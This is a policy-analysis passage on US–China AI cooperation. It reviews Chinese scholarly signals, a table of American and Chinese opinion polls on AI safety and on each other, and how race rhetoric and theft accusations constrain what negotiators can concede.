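Chinese scholars take a much greater risk when they disagree with a settled policy than when they debate an undecided one. In March 2022 Hu Wei, a scholar linked to an advisory office of China's cabinet, published an essay urging Beijing to distance itself from Vladimir Putin over Ukraine. Censors soon blocked the website that had published it. If Chinese scholars all oppose a proposal, the leadership may have already decided against it, or the scholars may all dislike it. Public disagreement among them is more informative because it suggests that Beijing has not decided and that a foreign proposal might still affect the result.

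Kyle Chan said at a Brookings event in October that a dialogue needed a "green light from the top in China", China Daily reported. Commentary can show that a subject has become permissible to discuss, but an official dialogue is much better evidence that Beijing will negotiate.

### What the two publics think

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI far more often than they have asked Chinese people. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) and a Politico poll described in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) both came out in September. Useful sources on how people in each country view the other are the Pew Research Center (2026), the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, and *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues). The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* covered students at elite Chinese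 universities.

| Poll | Who answered | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | American adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% yes, 9% no |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | American adults | Which worries you more, people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing it by themselves? | 52% people, 33% agents |
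| AP-NORC, autumn 2026 | American adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Which do you prioritise most in AI? | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| Politico, September 2026 | Americans | Is there a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity? | 63% yes |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | American adults | Which country is more advanced in AI? | 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats named the US; more in each party named China |
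| Chicago Council, July 2025 | Americans | Should the US pursue friendly cooperation with China? | 53% yes, up from 40% in 2024 |
| Kafura and colleagues, April–June 2025 | Chinese public | Is the US a friend of China? | 17% yes, 83% no |
| Jamestown Foundation, 2024 | Elite Chinese students | Does safe AI depend on US–China cooperation? | 26% thought AI would be safe whatever the level of cooperation |

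The AP-NORC results probably come from a 24–28 September survey of 2,140 adults, which had a margin of error of 2.9 points (AP-NORC, 2026).

None of these questions was about an agreement with China on AI misuse. The Quinnipiac result on people and agents suggests that Americans would approve of the aim of such an agreement, but many might dislike making it with China.

Poll wording matters most when a question makes people choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China. In April 2026, a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). In September, people were split when Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. "Stricter rules" probably sounds better than "slow down", and opinion may also have changed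 in the five months between the polls. Officials can therefore cite a poll for either position. The AI Policy Institute tried to reduce the effect of wording in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by pairing each option with its strongest objection and testing several wordings, though the institute campaigns for regulation.

Only 42% of Americans said they were following news about relations with China, according to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026). This low attention leaves a president considerable freedom to make a small deal, unless a rival politician gives voters a reason to care about it.

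Chinese respondents usually worry less about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The *Survey* of elite students found the same pattern, though the researchers acknowledged in the Alignment Forum discussion that there was much less data from China. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to contradict their government. But distrust of the United States does not rule out a deal, since a majority in the survey by Kafura and colleagues wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment.

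Chinese state media polls are better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of public opinion. During the May summit, CGTN (2026), China's international broadcaster, reported that 70.3% of its respondents considered a "constructive and strategically stable relationship" a public good. It had collected 9,618 answers in 24 hours from visitors to its foreign-language platforms. The respondents were not a representative sample, and the question used an official Chinese phrase.

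### When commentary makes concessions harder

Describing AI as a race with China can make even a useful agreement look like surrender. When plans for an AI dialogue emerged in spring 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that such talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property and that he would be "very wary of it". A Republican president who softened his position on China could therefore expect attacks from both parties.

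Official language also makes negotiation harder. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has described a contest between American and Chinese "stacks" of chips and models. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* reports that he thinks the United States should aim to have American models on American hardware handle as much of the world's AI use as possible. An official who measures success that way will see any limit on sales or releases as a loss, even if it keeps a dangerous model from criminals.

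Trump says the United States is far ahead of China in AI, but Pew found that more Americans think China leads than think the United States does. People who believe their country is behind may be less willing to accept any restraint, and a politician can win their support by promising to catch up.

Accusations of theft are harder to take back than talk of an AI race. Because Chinese companies have been publicly accused, critics will see a deal that leaves out distillation as forgiveness. Similarly, Chinese commentators have warned about containment, so a Chinese official who accepts an American safety proposal has to explain why it isn't part of that effort. The accusations may still be true, and keeping quiet about real theft would also do harm.

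Robert Wright, who writes NonZero, blames part of the problem on the press. In a passage quoted by New Savanna (2026), he suggested it might help if newspapers and the foreign policy establishment stopped criticising Trump whenever he sounded cooperative. Little direct evidence shows that their criticism changes what Trump does, and he often enjoys defying them. His advisers and Republican senators may be more sensitive to it.

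Negotiators can limit the political damage from public commentary by choosing measures that give critics little to attack. Screening DNA orders gives China no chips or models, and an American official can defend it as protection against terrorists without praising Beijing. A Chinese official would find it much harder to defend a limit on open-weight models at home if Washington had asked for it.
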